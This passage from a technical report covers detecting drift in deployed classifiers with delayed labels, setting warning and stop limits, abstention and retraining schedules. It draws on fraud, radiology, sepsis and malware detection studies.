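The ratios tested were 0.25, 1 and 2. Suppose a bank's true labels arrive 10 days late, and a new type of fraud raises the classifier's error rate steadily from 5% to 15%. The table shows what the bank knows on the day the error rate reaches 15%.

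| Duration of the change | $\rho$ | Age of the cases receiving labels | Error rate they show | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 days | 0.25 | 10 days, three quarters of the way through the change | 12.5% | 15% |
| 10 days | 1 | 10 days, when the change began | 5% | 15% |
| 5 days | 2 | 10 days, five days before the change began | 5% | 15% |

At a ratio of 0.25, the operator has a slightly outdated view of a real problem. At a ratio of 1 or more, the operator sees no problem in the labels on the day the error rate peaks. If the fraudsters then switch methods, the operator may confirm the first attack only after the second has begun. Retraining on those labels would also teach the new model a pattern that is already disappearing.

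Awad and Sengar ran 15 learning programs on six artificial data streams of 100,000 cases, each with one change in the relation between inputs and labels. Performance generally fell as the ratio grew. The one consistent exception, a program that uses recent true labels as an input, improved slightly at a ratio of 0.25 before getting worse. When the programs reclassified earlier cases after learning from newer labels, they recovered most of the lost performance. This helps only where someone can still revise the decision, for example by investigating a payment again.

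These programs updated themselves with every label, so the size of their losses does not apply to a model that stays fixed for months. The ratio is also of little use for sudden changes. Half of the streams changed in a single step, which puts the ratio in the thousands for any realistic delay, so the delay in days is more informative for them. Awad and Sengar could not calculate the ratio for real data because nobody knew how long the changes took. An operator can still use the ratio for planning. If past fraud campaigns took two to six weeks to spread, a labelling delay of 10 days gives ratios between about 0.7 and 0.2.

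Operators can sometimes estimate the eventual number of frauds from the labels that arrive first. If customers normally report 60% of frauds within 10 days, 30 reports in that time suggest a total of about 50. Solozobov calls this outcome-maturity modelling and notes that it fails if the reporting pattern changes. For example, if criminals switch to small payments that customers take longer to notice, early reports fall and the classifier seems to have improved.

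Labels can also become less reliable. *Diagnostic Signal Decay and the Signal Fidelity Index* (2025), from Massachusetts General Hospital's CLAI research group, describes a study of American hospital claims from 2016 to 2018. Patients first diagnosed with a specific condition, such as Alzheimer's disease, were increasingly given a code for unspecified dementia on later visits. A classifier that names the type of dementia would appear to make more mistakes when scored against these later codes, even if its answers were right.

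### Tests on inputs and outputs

Tests on unlabelled data compare a recent sample with a reference sample. The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does this for one number at a time, such as the transaction amount or the model's score. For every possible value $x$, it takes the share of each sample at or below $x$ and finds the largest gap:

$$D = \max_x \left| F_{ref}(x) - F_{new}(x) \right|$$

If 30% of the reference transactions and 38% of the recent ones are for €20 or less, and the gap between the two shares is smaller at every other amount, then $D$ is 0.08. With 1,000 transactions in each sample, a gap above about 0.06 is significant at the 5% level, so the test detects a change. With 100,000 in each, a gap of 0.006 is enough. A bank with many transactions will therefore get alarms for differences far too small to matter, and a clinic with few patients may get no alarm even when the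 difference is large.

Jensen-Shannon divergence measures the difference between two whole distributions, $P$ and $Q$, which can also be shares of categories. It compares each of them with their average, $M = (P+Q)/2$:

$$JS(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}$$

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If online payments grow from 20% to 40% of transactions, it is about 0.035. To tell whether a value is unusual, the operator needs to calculate the divergence between ordinary months first and set the alarm above its usual range. Banks often use a similar measure, the population stability index, with a fixed limit of 0.2. Solozobov notes that this limit has no theoretical basis and no known error rate.

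The choice of reference sample affects which changes the tests can detect. A fixed reference, such as the month before release, reveals slow changes as they add up, but it also produces alarms for seasonal changes, such as those at Christmas. A sliding reference, such as the previous month, adapts to new conditions, so it can miss a slow decline completely. A reference from the same season a year earlier avoids some of the seasonal alarms.

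Testing every feature separately increases false alarms. With 50 independent features, each tested at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm per check is 92%. Testing the model's score instead requires only one test and gives more weight to the features that affect decisions.

*STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) also monitors the model's behaviour. It trains a second model, the student, to imitate the classifier's decisions on the original training data. In service, both models classify every new input, and a standard error-based detector tracks how often they disagree. Each disagreement counts as an error by the student, so the detector needs no true labels. If the inputs move into an unfamiliar region, the two models are likely to disagree more often. In tests on 19 data streams, the method was competitive with other detectors and more conservative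 in raising alarms. But it can't detect pure concept drift either, because both models are fixed and depend only on the inputs.

### Estimating performance without labels

An alarm from an input test does not tell the operator how many more mistakes to expect. Two methods try to estimate this from the classifier's confidence. Confidence-based performance estimation, which the monitoring company NannyML developed, assumes that the model is well calibrated. Adding up the probabilities $\hat p_i$ of the flagged cases then gives the expected number of true positives, and the total over all cases gives the expected number of ill patients. The estimated recall is

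$$\widehat{\text{recall}} = \frac{\sum_{i\ \text{flagged}} \hat p_i}{\sum_{\text{all } i} \hat p_i}$$

Suppose a model flags 40 of 1,000 patients, with an average probability of 0.7, and gives the other 960 an average of 0.01. The expected counts are 28 true positives among the flagged patients and 9.6 missed cases among the rest, so the estimated recall is 28 out of 37.6, or 74%.

Average thresholded confidence estimates a classifier's accuracy without requiring calibrated probabilities. The developer uses labelled test data to find the confidence threshold at which the share of predictions above it equals the model's accuracy. If the model is 92% accurate on the test data, 92% of its predictions there exceed the threshold. In service, the estimated accuracy is the share of new predictions above the same threshold, so if only 85% exceed it next month, the estimate falls to 85%.

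Both methods can work under covariate shift. If a hospital starts to receive blurrier images and the model's confidence drops by the right amount, the estimate falls along with the true performance. But the methods assume that predictions made with a given confidence are right as often as they were on the test data, and concept drift breaks that assumption. Suppose a new form of the disease appears in the example above, and 30 of the 960 unflagged patients are ill instead of about 10. If their scans look like those of healthy patients, their probabilities stay near 0.01 and the estimated recall stays at 74%, while the true recall is 28 out of 58, or 48%. Label shift can cause the same kind of error, as with the pneumonia detector whose probabilities still reflect the August prevalence in January.

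Solozobov tested three signals that need no labels: the distribution of scores, the distributions of 52 features, and the model's uncertainty. His data covered 590,540 online transactions over 182 days, 3.5% of them fraudulent. He trained a simple classifier on the first 30 days and altered the five later 30-day periods in three ways. The table shows how often his combined score reacted and how the classifier's F1 changed in the last period.

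| Alteration | Periods in which the score reacted | F1 in the last period |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.142 |
| Random noise in three features | 5 of 5 | 0.123 |
| Noise and changed labels | 5 of 5 | 0.041 |
| Changed labels only | 0 of 5 | 0.008 |

The monitoring failed completely where the classifier's F1 fell most. This was inevitable because Solozobov changed only the labels, which the monitoring signals did not use. The experiment illustrates this blind spot but does not measure how often real fraud changes in this way.

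The perfect detection rates are also less impressive than they look. In the first altered period, noise alone left F1 essentially unchanged (0.179 compared with 0.178), yet this harmless shift was still counted as a detection by the combined score. Solozobov also defined detection as a difference of more than 0.05 from the score on the unaltered data for the same period. Operators can't make that comparison, because they have only one version of each period's data.

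Solozobov also proposes rating the evidence along with the classifier. His score falls as the newest labels get older and as the share of labelled cases shrinks. With his settings, it dropped below his minimum of 0.5 after about 32 days without new labels, even when no drift occurred. That figure depends on his chosen decay rate and on a weak classifier whose score started close to the minimum, so other operators would need their own figures. The idea is still a useful safeguard, since a monitoring screen may show no alarms only because there are no recent labels.

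### Chest X-rays during COVID-19

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers a large, sudden change with a known date. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. They tracked the average AUC of a classifier for 14 findings, such as pneumonia, through the first wave of infections. They also ran a drift detector that combined image features with the classifier's outputs.

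In the study by Kore and colleagues, the classifier's AUC stayed fairly stable, while the drift detector signalled the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay. They correctly conclude that performance monitoring is a poor way to detect drift, but most operators want to detect harm. On this evidence, an alarm would have led operators to investigate a classifier whose measured performance had hardly changed. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* discusses the study and asks what action is justified when signals disagree like this.

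The stable AUC does not prove that the classifier was safe, either. None of the 14 findings was COVID-19, so the score did not measure how well the classifier handled the new disease. The labels came from a program that extracted diagnoses from radiologists' reports, and a new disease could change how radiologists write them. Averages can also hide changes in single diseases. When the researchers altered the mix of patients from different hospital sites, the average scores moved by less than 3%, but F1 for some diseases moved more. The scores for single diseases were also noisier, so tracking all of them would produce more false alarms.

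The study also shows how much data such a detector needs. Kore and colleagues gradually raised the share of male patients in a sample. With 500 images, the detector never came close to a significant result. With 4,000, it reached one when they had replaced 40% of the sample with images of men. A hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day would need 40 days to collect that many. The detector also responded to a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% increase in those over 65, and the researchers could not explain why. A hospital should therefore test its detector on the changes it is most worried about before relying on it.

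Kore and colleagues also describe how an audit can go wrong when the population changes. Suppose 10% of a system's alarms for men are false, and 20% of its alarms for women. If the auditors always check alarms for 90 men and 10 women, they will report that 11% of alarms are false. If the hospital's patients change from mostly men to 90% women, the true figure rises to 19%, but the audit still gives 11%. Here an input test is useful even though labels are available, because the auditors can use it to detect the change and adjust their sample.

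### How radiologists monitor AI in practice

Hospitals use few of these methods. For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States between April and June 2024. Ten were not monitoring their AI systems, mostly because the projects were still in early trials. The most common method was comparing the system's past results with radiologists' reports by hand. Only one radiologist described using software to extract diagnoses from the reports, and statistical drift detection was rare.

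The researchers had looked for radiologists with experience of AI or an interest in it, so monitoring was probably even less common elsewhere at the time. In a 2022 survey that they cite, 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the accuracy of their AI with radiologists' diagnoses. Practice may have improved since, but a better detector would not remove the obstacles that the radiologists described, which were a lack of time and staff and, for some, no help with monitoring from the supplier.

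Some hospitals give radiologists a button to record whether they agree with the AI. One interviewee objected that "you often click the errors rather than the normals", and others said that many colleagues did not click at all. The number of clicks depends on how busy and motivated people are, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate. A random sample of 50 cases a month, checked by somebody with time set aside for it, would give a rough but unbiased estimate. Comparing the AI's results with radiologists' reports can miss errors, because a radiologist who saw the AI's answer before writing the report may have repeated its mistake.

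Pooling data across hospitals would shorten the wait for rare cases. In the earlier example, one site needed 30 days to collect 150 positive cases; ten similar sites together would need three days. The American College of Radiology has launched a registry called Assess-AI to monitor the performance of imaging AI across the United States. Pooling works best for detecting changes that affect every site, such as a new disease. If one hospital replaces its scanner, data from the other nine will make the effect harder to detect, so the registry also has to report results for each site.

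## Judging the safety cost of an old classifier and limiting its use

When monitoring shows that a classifier is getting worse, its operator has to decide whether to keep using it until a replacement is ready. Besides the fall in its score, the operator needs to know how many more cases now go wrong, what happens to the people involved, and whether staff would do better without the classifier.

### From error rates to consequences

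Suppose a classifier handles 100,000 cases a month, of which 1,000 are positive and 99,000 are negative. As the model ages, its recall falls from 95% to 85%, and its false-positive rate (the share of negative cases it flags) rises from 2% to 3%. The last row of the table is based on an assumed ten minutes of staff time per alarm.

| Per month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases found | 950 | 850 |
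| Positive cases missed | 50 | 150 |
| False alarms | 1,980 | 2,970 |
| Precision | 32% | 22% |
| Accuracy | 98.0% | 96.9% |
| Staff time spent on alarms | 488 hours | 637 hours |

Accuracy falls by only about one percentage point, but the number of missed cases triples. The one-point rise in the false-positive rate adds 990 false alarms because there are so many negative cases.

Whether the extra misses and false alarms are worth tolerating depends on how bad each one is. Decision curve analysis, a method used in medicine, combines them into a single number called net benefit:

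$$\text{net benefit} = TP - w \cdot FP$$

Here $TP$ is the number of positive cases found, $FP$ is the number of false alarms, and $w$ is the harm of one false alarm as a fraction of the benefit of finding one case. (Researchers usually divide the result by the number of cases.) If finding one case is worth 19 false alarms, $w$ is 1/19 and the net benefit falls from 846 to 694. If finding one case is worth only three false alarms, the net benefit falls from 290 to −140, and the operator would be better off with no classifier. The classifier breaks even when the number of false alarms that finding one case is worth equals the number it raises per case found, which rises from 2.1 to 3.5. A cancer detector would normally still be worth using at 3.5, but a program that blocks customers' payments might not be.

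An operator should compare a model's precision with its value at release, because low precision alone does not mean that the model has declined. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* covers 31,951 hospital stays, 1,049 of them with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At the chosen threshold, the model identified 62% of the sepsis cases and raised about six false alerts for every true one, which is roughly 650 cases found, 400 missed and 3,800 false alerts. Sepsis is rare enough that even a new model can produce this ratio.

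The number of mistakes also differs from the number of people harmed. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes five stages: a weakness in the data or model, a wrong output, the response of staff, a changed decision, and harm. Staff can stop this process before it reaches harm. If a second check catches 60% of missed cases in time, 40 of the 100 extra misses in the example remain.

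The share of errors that staff catch is rarely known. One of the few measurements that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite comes from 16 Kenyan clinics that used a language model to advise clinicians. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes, so about 42% did not. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days. The 42% may not apply to classifiers, because written advice differs from an alarm. Correct alarms can also do harm, for example if they produce more referrals than specialists can handle and everybody waits longer.

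### What happened to medical models

The largest record of a medical model declining in service comes from the US Veterans Health Administration, whose Care Assessment Needs model estimates a patient's risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. The administration trained the version studied on data from 2016 and put it into service in January 2019, about two years later. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated the scores of more than 5 million veterans for each December from 2016 to 2020 and checked which veterans had been admitted or had died by the following March.

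Among veterans in the top tenth of risk, the share who died or were hospitalized (the model's precision) fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. Kolla and colleagues calculate that this decline came with 18,288 additional false positives. Nearly all of the fall is due to a lower rate of bad outcomes among veterans overall, which dropped from 3.8% to 3.0%. The score is a percentile rank, so the model flags about a tenth of veterans every year, and more of them are false positives when there are fewer true cases. The model's recall was about 48% in both the first and the final year, and its AUC was stable. With the 2016 recall and the final year's outcome rate, precision would have been 14.4%.

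Kolla and colleagues associate the decline mainly with the COVID-19 pandemic. Precision was steady for the first three sets of scores, then fell by 2.7 points for the December 2019 scores, the largest single drop. The outcomes for those scores ran only until March 2020, mostly before the pandemic disrupted American hospitals, so something else probably contributed to that drop. The pandemic could also have changed the meaning of a false positive, since a very ill veteran who stayed away from hospital and survived would count as one.

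The study showed damage to a quality measure, the share of high-risk veterans who receive palliative care (care that relieves the symptoms of serious illness). From 2018 to 2020, false positives rose from 61% to 69% of the high-risk veterans who received this care. The measure stayed between 2.6% and 2.9% over the same years, so a manager watching it would have noticed almost nothing. Kolla and colleagues did not show that any patient came to harm, and they did not report whether staff compensated for the change.

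In a longer study, *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in patients already in hospital. They built the models from admissions to veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on the following nine years. The tests used old records, so the models could not affect any patient, and staff had nothing to compensate for. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports that the AUC stayed at roughly 0.75, while the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

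All seven models increasingly overestimated the risk. The overestimate kept growing for the regression models but stayed small for the random forest and the neural network. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) found a similar decline in calibration in models that predict death within 30 days of admission. A hospital that treated everybody above a fixed predicted risk would have treated more and more patients who did not need treatment, even though the models still ranked patients about as well.

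EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, had the same fault, but worse. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports results from 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the average prediction was 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and the average prediction was 7.6%. A hospital that compared its results with these later predictions could have had twice the average death rate and still appeared to be doing better than expected, so an old model can hide harm that it did not cause.

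The clearest example of staff stepping in comes from the start of the pandemic. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts from a widely used sepsis model made by Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems. It compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of hospital patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but alerts rose by 43%, from 953 a day to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

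Wong and colleagues point out that the hospitals had cancelled planned surgery, which left them with sicker patients. But the loss of healthier patients explains only part of the rise. If all 953 daily alerts had come from patients who would have been there anyway, the share would have risen to 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from an increase in patients who set off the model, whether they had sepsis or COVID-19.

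At the University of Michigan, nurses reported too many sepsis alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy or what happened to patients, so their study shows a heavier workload but can't show whether the predictions got worse or whether the pause was the right decision. Even correct alerts might have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections.

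The breast-ultrasound study described at the start of the report was also retrospective, so no patients were harmed and no staff responded to the models' results. But Cai and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which reflects the consequences of using a model better than AUC does. The model whose AUC fell after the imaging software update had a lower net benefit at almost every risk threshold at which a doctor might act. The two models whose AUC rose had a higher net benefit over a wide middle range of thresholds. A clinic using the first model would have had good reason to stop before installing the update.

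These studies don't show whether ageing classifiers have injured patients, because the researchers didn't follow the effects of individual errors on patients' health. Sebin and Karaman Sebin found that 16% of 266 official incident reports about medical devices with machine learning described actual harm. But the reports don't include the number of uses, which is needed to calculate a rate, and they seldom separate the software's contribution from that of the hardware or the staff.

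### Setting warning and stop limits

Without good data on harm, operators have to base their limits on the errors they will tolerate. It is best to set these limits before release, when nobody is yet under pressure to keep the system running. Suppose the operator in the first example can accept at most 100 missed cases a month, and staff can check at most 3,500 alarms. With 1,000 positive cases, recall must be at least 90%. At that recall, 900 of the 3,500 alarms would be true and at most 2,600 could be false, which is a false-positive rate of 2.6%. The old model, with 150 misses and 3,820 alarms, exceeds both limits and should already be out of use.

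Limiting the number of errors as well as the error rate protects against changes in how common positive cases are. If positive cases double from 1,000 to 2,000 a month, a classifier with 90% recall misses 200 a month instead of 100.

A warning limit gives the operator time to prepare. It should be far enough from the stop limit to cover the decline that happens in the meantime:

$$\text{warning recall} = \text{stop recall} + r\,(t_c + t_a)$$

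Here $r$ is the expected loss of recall per month, $t_c$ is the time needed to confirm a fall in recall, and $t_a$ is the time needed to arrange an alternative. If recall falls by one percentage point a month, and it takes six weeks to confirm the fall and two weeks to arrange an alternative, then the warning limit is 92%.

The operator also has to decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the classifier found 138 of the latest 150 confirmed positive cases, or 92%. The 95% margin of error is about four points, so the true recall could be above or below the 90% limit. One rule is to suspend a classifier only when the data show its recall is below the limit, but this keeps some bad classifiers in use. A stricter rule is to suspend it unless the data show its recall is above the limit, though some good classifiers will then be suspended too. The stricter rule suits systems whose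 misses are dangerous, but it requires many labels. A classifier with a true recall of 92% would need about 500 confirmed positive cases for an even chance of passing at the usual 5% significance level.

AUC is a poor choice for a stop limit. *Validation is not enough* reports that calibration got worse before AUC did in several clinical systems, and that AUC stayed acceptable for long periods afterwards. The veterans' and kidney-injury models behaved similarly. A simple way to limit calibration error is to set a maximum ratio of predicted to observed cases. EuroSCORE's ratio rose from 1.4 to 2.7, so it would have crossed a limit of 2 during the study.

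Limits on performance only work if labels keep arriving. If they stop, a limit on model age still protects the operator. The operator can set this limit from the tests on past data described earlier, for example by choosing the oldest age at which recall was still above 90% for 19 of every 20 training cutoffs. But age alone is a rough guide. The precision of the veterans' model was steady for three yearly sets of scores, and then most of its decline came within a single year. Davis and colleagues recommend updating models in response to periods of rapid change, not only on a yearly or twice-yearly schedule. An age limit therefore works best as a backup to limits on performance.

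A full set of limits for the example might look like this. The ages and waiting times are invented, and a real operator would take them from its own tests.

| What the operator tracks | Warning | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Missed positive cases | 80 a month | 100 a month |
| Alarms | 3,200 a month | 3,500 a month |
| Time since the last reliable estimate of recall | 45 days | 90 days |
| Model age | 180 days | 250 days |
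| Change of equipment or imaging software | The supplier announces it | It takes effect before anyone has tested the classifier with it |

Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose a similar system for hospitals that specifies signals, responsible people and responses for each of five stages. The responses include restricting use, returning to an earlier version and suspending the model. They give no universal numbers because acceptable error rates depend on the use, the staff available and the alternatives. Nobody has tested the system prospectively, so there is no evidence that it reduces harm.

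### Who may suspend the system

A stop limit has little value if nobody on duty has the authority to act on it. Wong and colleagues hold that any health system that uses alerts is responsible for being able to assess and disable them quickly. Sebin and Karaman Sebin assign responsibility by type of problem. The hospital and the model's owner or developer deal with falling performance, clinical leaders deal with alarms that overload staff, and the safety team deals with injuries.

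Food safety has a longer tradition of such rules. In *Artificial Intelligence in Postharvest Food Safety Control of Animal-Source Foods*, Bittsánszky, Bilicki and colleagues (2026) expect a mature control system to specify which signal raises the alarm, who approves the response, how staff record it and how somebody later verifies that it worked. They found that many published systems leave unclear who has the authority to decide and how errors are handled.

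It makes sense to let more people stop a classifier than restart it. A senior nurse or shift manager could suspend it immediately, while restarting it would require test results and approval from someone not responsible for keeping the service running. If an outside company supplies the classifier, the contract should let the operator switch it off without the company's consent. Staff also need a way to see whether the classifier is on, because otherwise they may think the absence of alarms means nothing is wrong.

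### Changing the threshold or narrowing the use

The quickest alternative to complete suspension is to change the alarm threshold, which does not require a new model. This works well if the classifier still ranks cases correctly, as in the London mammography study, where researchers raised a cut-off that was too low.

If the classifier has become worse at ranking cases, a new threshold only trades one kind of error for another. Suppose that lowering the threshold in the first example raises recall from 85% to 92% but doubles the false-positive rate to 6%. Misses fall from 150 to 80, which is within the limit of 100. But alarms rise to 6,860, almost twice what the staff can check, and there are about 42 more false alarms for each additional case found. No threshold between these two is likely to meet both limits, so the operator needs another remedy.

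Recalibration corrects the stated probabilities without changing the order of the cases. It has no effect on a system like the veterans' model because, as Kolla and colleagues note, that model uses percentile ranks, so the same patients would stay on the list.

Narrowing the conditions of use works better when the errors are concentrated in one place. Suppose 20% of the cases come from a new scanner, and recall is 55% on that scanner and 92.5% on the older ones. Overall recall is then 85%, as in the example. Of the 150 missed cases, 90 come from the new scanner and 60 from the older ones. The operator can keep using the classifier on the older scanners and have staff assess the new scanner's 20,000 cases without it.

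The restriction has to depend on something staff know before the classifier runs, such as the scanner, the hospital or the type of seabed. The operator should also confirm the weakness on new data, because the worst of 20 small groups of patients will often look bad by chance.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar cases

A classifier can also abstain, giving no answer on cases it is likely to get wrong and passing them to somebody else. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) presents Transcendent, a system that does this for malware detectors. It compares each new app with examples that the developers used to calibrate the system.

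1. For every calibration example, calculate a nonconformity score, which is high if the example is unusual for its class. For a linear classifier such as Drebin, the score can be based on how close an app is to the boundary between benign and malicious.
2. When a new app arrives, let the classifier predict its class and calculate the new app's own score, $\alpha_{new}$.
3. Find the share of the $n$ calibration examples in that class that are at least as unusual:

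$$p = \frac{\#\{i : \alpha_i \ge \alpha_{new}\}}{n}$$

4. Reject the prediction if $p$ is below the threshold for that class.

If only 3 of 100 benign calibration apps are as close to the boundary as the new one, $p$ is 0.03. With a threshold of 0.10, the system would quarantine the app instead of labeling it benign.

Barbero and colleagues tested Transcendent with Drebin on 232,848 benign and 26,387 malicious Android apps. They trained and calibrated on apps from 2014, then tested on apps from the following 48 months without retraining. They chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 on accepted apps while rejecting less than 15% of the calibration data. Three versions of the system differ in how they obtain calibration examples. The inductive version sets aside one part of the data, while the other two divide the data into ten parts and use each in turn. The table gives the AUT for F1,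 which is the average F1 over the test months.

| Version | All apps, no rejection | Accepted apps | Rejected apps | Computing time (CPU hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 11.5 |
| Approximate transductive | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 46.1 |
| Cross-conformal | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 35.6 |

In the first two versions, F1 on accepted apps stayed above 0.8 for two years, which Barbero and colleagues describe as doubling the model's lifespan. Rejecting apps according to the classifier's own probabilities worked much less well, with an AUT on accepted apps between 0.39 and 0.53. This was barely better than with no rejection, and in one version it was slightly worse.

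An F1 of zero in the table means that Drebin would have caught none of the malware among the rejected apps. This is a strong result, but Barbero and colleagues interpret the zeros to mean that Drebin would have misclassified every rejected app. F1 cannot establish this, because it ignores benign apps that the classifier correctly labels benign. Some of the benign apps in quarantine may therefore have been there unnecessarily.

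The system rejected an average of 26.45 apps a day, nearly a fifth of the roughly 142 a day in the whole collection. Barbero and colleagues compare such numbers with an earlier estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day, so the workload seems manageable for a collection of this size. At the same rejection rate, that company could support a service that receives about 430 apps a day, but an app store that receives 10,000 a day would have to examine almost 1,900.

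The rejection rate rose slowly every year, so the workload also grows as the model ages. The operator could therefore also stop using the model when the share of rejected cases passes a set limit. The cross-conformal version gives the operator some control in service, because it accepts a prediction only if enough of its ten parts agree. Requiring more of them to agree makes the system more cautious but creates more work.

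In the example with 100,000 cases a month, rejecting 15% would send 15,000 cases to staff. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 2,500 hours, about four times as long as checking all the old model's alarms. If 500 cases arrive each day and staff can review only 400, the backlog reaches 3,000 after 30 days, and a new case then waits more than a week. The rejected cases are the ones most likely to contain new threats, so a long queue could cancel out much of the benefit of rejecting them.

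Abstention, like monitoring without labels, can miss a new kind of malware that looks like an ordinary benign app to the classifier. Such malware will be far from the boundary and get a high $p$, so the system accepts it. The method for recognising unfamiliar cases therefore needs its own test. In *High Time for Pathology AI*, Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) say the same of warnings about unfamiliar images in pathology, and want hospitals to decide in advance when a system should abstain and who then takes over.

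### Human review and the earlier procedure

Operators often respond to a declining classifier by asking people to check its answers. Checking the alarms reduces the harm from false ones but doesn't find the cases the classifier missed. In the first example, the declining model leaves 96,180 cases unflagged, and 150 of them, or one in 641, are positive. Reviewing a random tenth of the unflagged cases would find about 15 of the 150 at best. Reviewers will find more if they start with the cases that scored just below the threshold.

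People can also accept a classifier's mistakes. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a randomised study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed written cases with AI help. Systematically biased AI advice lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing them explanations of the advice did not significantly reduce this loss. Having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the classifier's answer should reduce the effect, though it takes longer. Staff also accept fewer alarms as the number of alarms grows. A classifier that produces more false alarms therefore needs more careful review, but its users are less inclined to provide it.

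The last option is to return to the procedure that staff used before the classifier. Whether this is safer depends on how good that procedure was. If staff found 80% of positive cases without the classifier, switching off a classifier with a recall of 85% would increase missed cases from 150 to 200 a month. Missed cases would fall to 100 if staff found 90%. The operator should therefore measure the earlier procedure's performance before release and consider it when setting the stop limits.

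Pausing sepsis alerts could cause similar harm. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combines 18 studies and finds that patients in departments with an alert system had a 19% lower risk of death (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). If 14% of patients die without alerts, a 19% reduction would save about 27 lives per 1,000 patients. This is only an association, as the departments may have improved their care in other ways when they introduced the alerts. The figure also describes alert systems in general, so it may not apply to a model that has begun to raise alarms for a fifth of all patients.

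Going back to an earlier version of the classifier makes sense if the trouble began with a faulty update. If the classifier is doing badly because it is too old, the previous version is usually older still and may do even worse.

The earlier procedure also has to remain usable. Staff lose practice when a classifier does the work for years, and managers may have moved some of them to other jobs. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend defining procedures for downtime in advance, but note that researchers have hardly measured the loss of skill. An operator can test the earlier procedure by switching the classifier off for a day at a quiet time, with extra staff present, and counting how many cases staff process and how many they miss.

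## Deciding when to retrain if the new model arrives late

Operators usually retrain a classifier that has become too old. But the replacement enters service only after the total delay, and conditions may have changed again by then. Operators therefore have to decide when to start an update, and whether one that arrives so late is worth making.

### Four policies

| Policy | When an update starts | Main weakness |
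|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | At set intervals, such as every 90 days | Some updates come when nothing has changed |
| Error trigger | When the error rate on labelled cases passes a limit | It needs labels, and random variation can set it off |
| Drift trigger | When a drift detector signals a change | The change may be harmless, or too gradual to detect |
| No retraining | Never | Any lasting decline goes uncorrected |

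Retraining on a trigger instead of a schedule can save little time, because it replaces the wait for the next training cutoff with the time needed to detect the change. In the earlier example, confirming a fall in recall from 95% to 90% took 40 days. The average wait on a 90-day schedule is 45 days, so the trigger would save only five days on average.

### When the loss keeps growing with age

The best retraining interval depends on the cost of using an old model and the cost of an update. For simplicity, the following two cases assume that performance declines along a smooth, known curve and that every update costs the same.

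In the first case, the loss grows by the same amount each day. Suppose a bank faces 400 frauds a day and its classifier loses 0.2 percentage points of recall for each day of model age. It then misses 0.8 more frauds a day for each day of age. Call this number $g$, and let $C$ be the cost of one update in the same unit, here 1,000 missed frauds. With a total delay $L$ and a retraining interval $P$, the average model age is $L + P/2$, so the average cost per day is

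$$g\left(L + \frac{P}{2}\right) + \frac{C}{P}$$

A longer interval raises the first term and lowers the second. The sum is lowest where its derivative, $g/2 - C/P^2$, is zero:

$$P = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{g}}$$

With $C = 1{,}000$ and $g = 0.8$, the best interval is 50 days. The delay $L$ does not appear in the formula, so this holds whether the delay is a week or a year. The delay still adds $gL$ missed frauds a day, whatever the interval. At the bank's 38 days, that is about 30 a day, compared with 20 from ageing in service and 20 for the updates themselves.

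A team with a roughly sensible retraining schedule gains more from faster deployment than from fine-tuning the interval. Halving the interval from 50 days to 25, or doubling it to 100, raises the cost that depends on it from 40 to 50 a day. Cutting the deployment delay from 38 days to 17 would save about 17 a day.

### When the loss levels off

In the second case, the loss rises quickly at first and then approaches a maximum, because a very old model has little left to lose. At age $a$ the daily loss is

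$$M\left(1 - e^{-a/T}\right)$$

where $M$ is the maximum and $T$ is the time constant, the age at which the model has lost about 63% of the maximum. Compared with a very old model, a model of age $a$ therefore saves $M e^{-a/T}$ a day. A new model enters service at age $L$, so the most that it can ever save is

$$\int_L^\infty M e^{-a/T}\,da = M T e^{-L/T}$$

Retraining pays in the long run only if this exceeds the cost $C$ of the update, which means that

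$$L < T \ln\frac{MT}{C}$$

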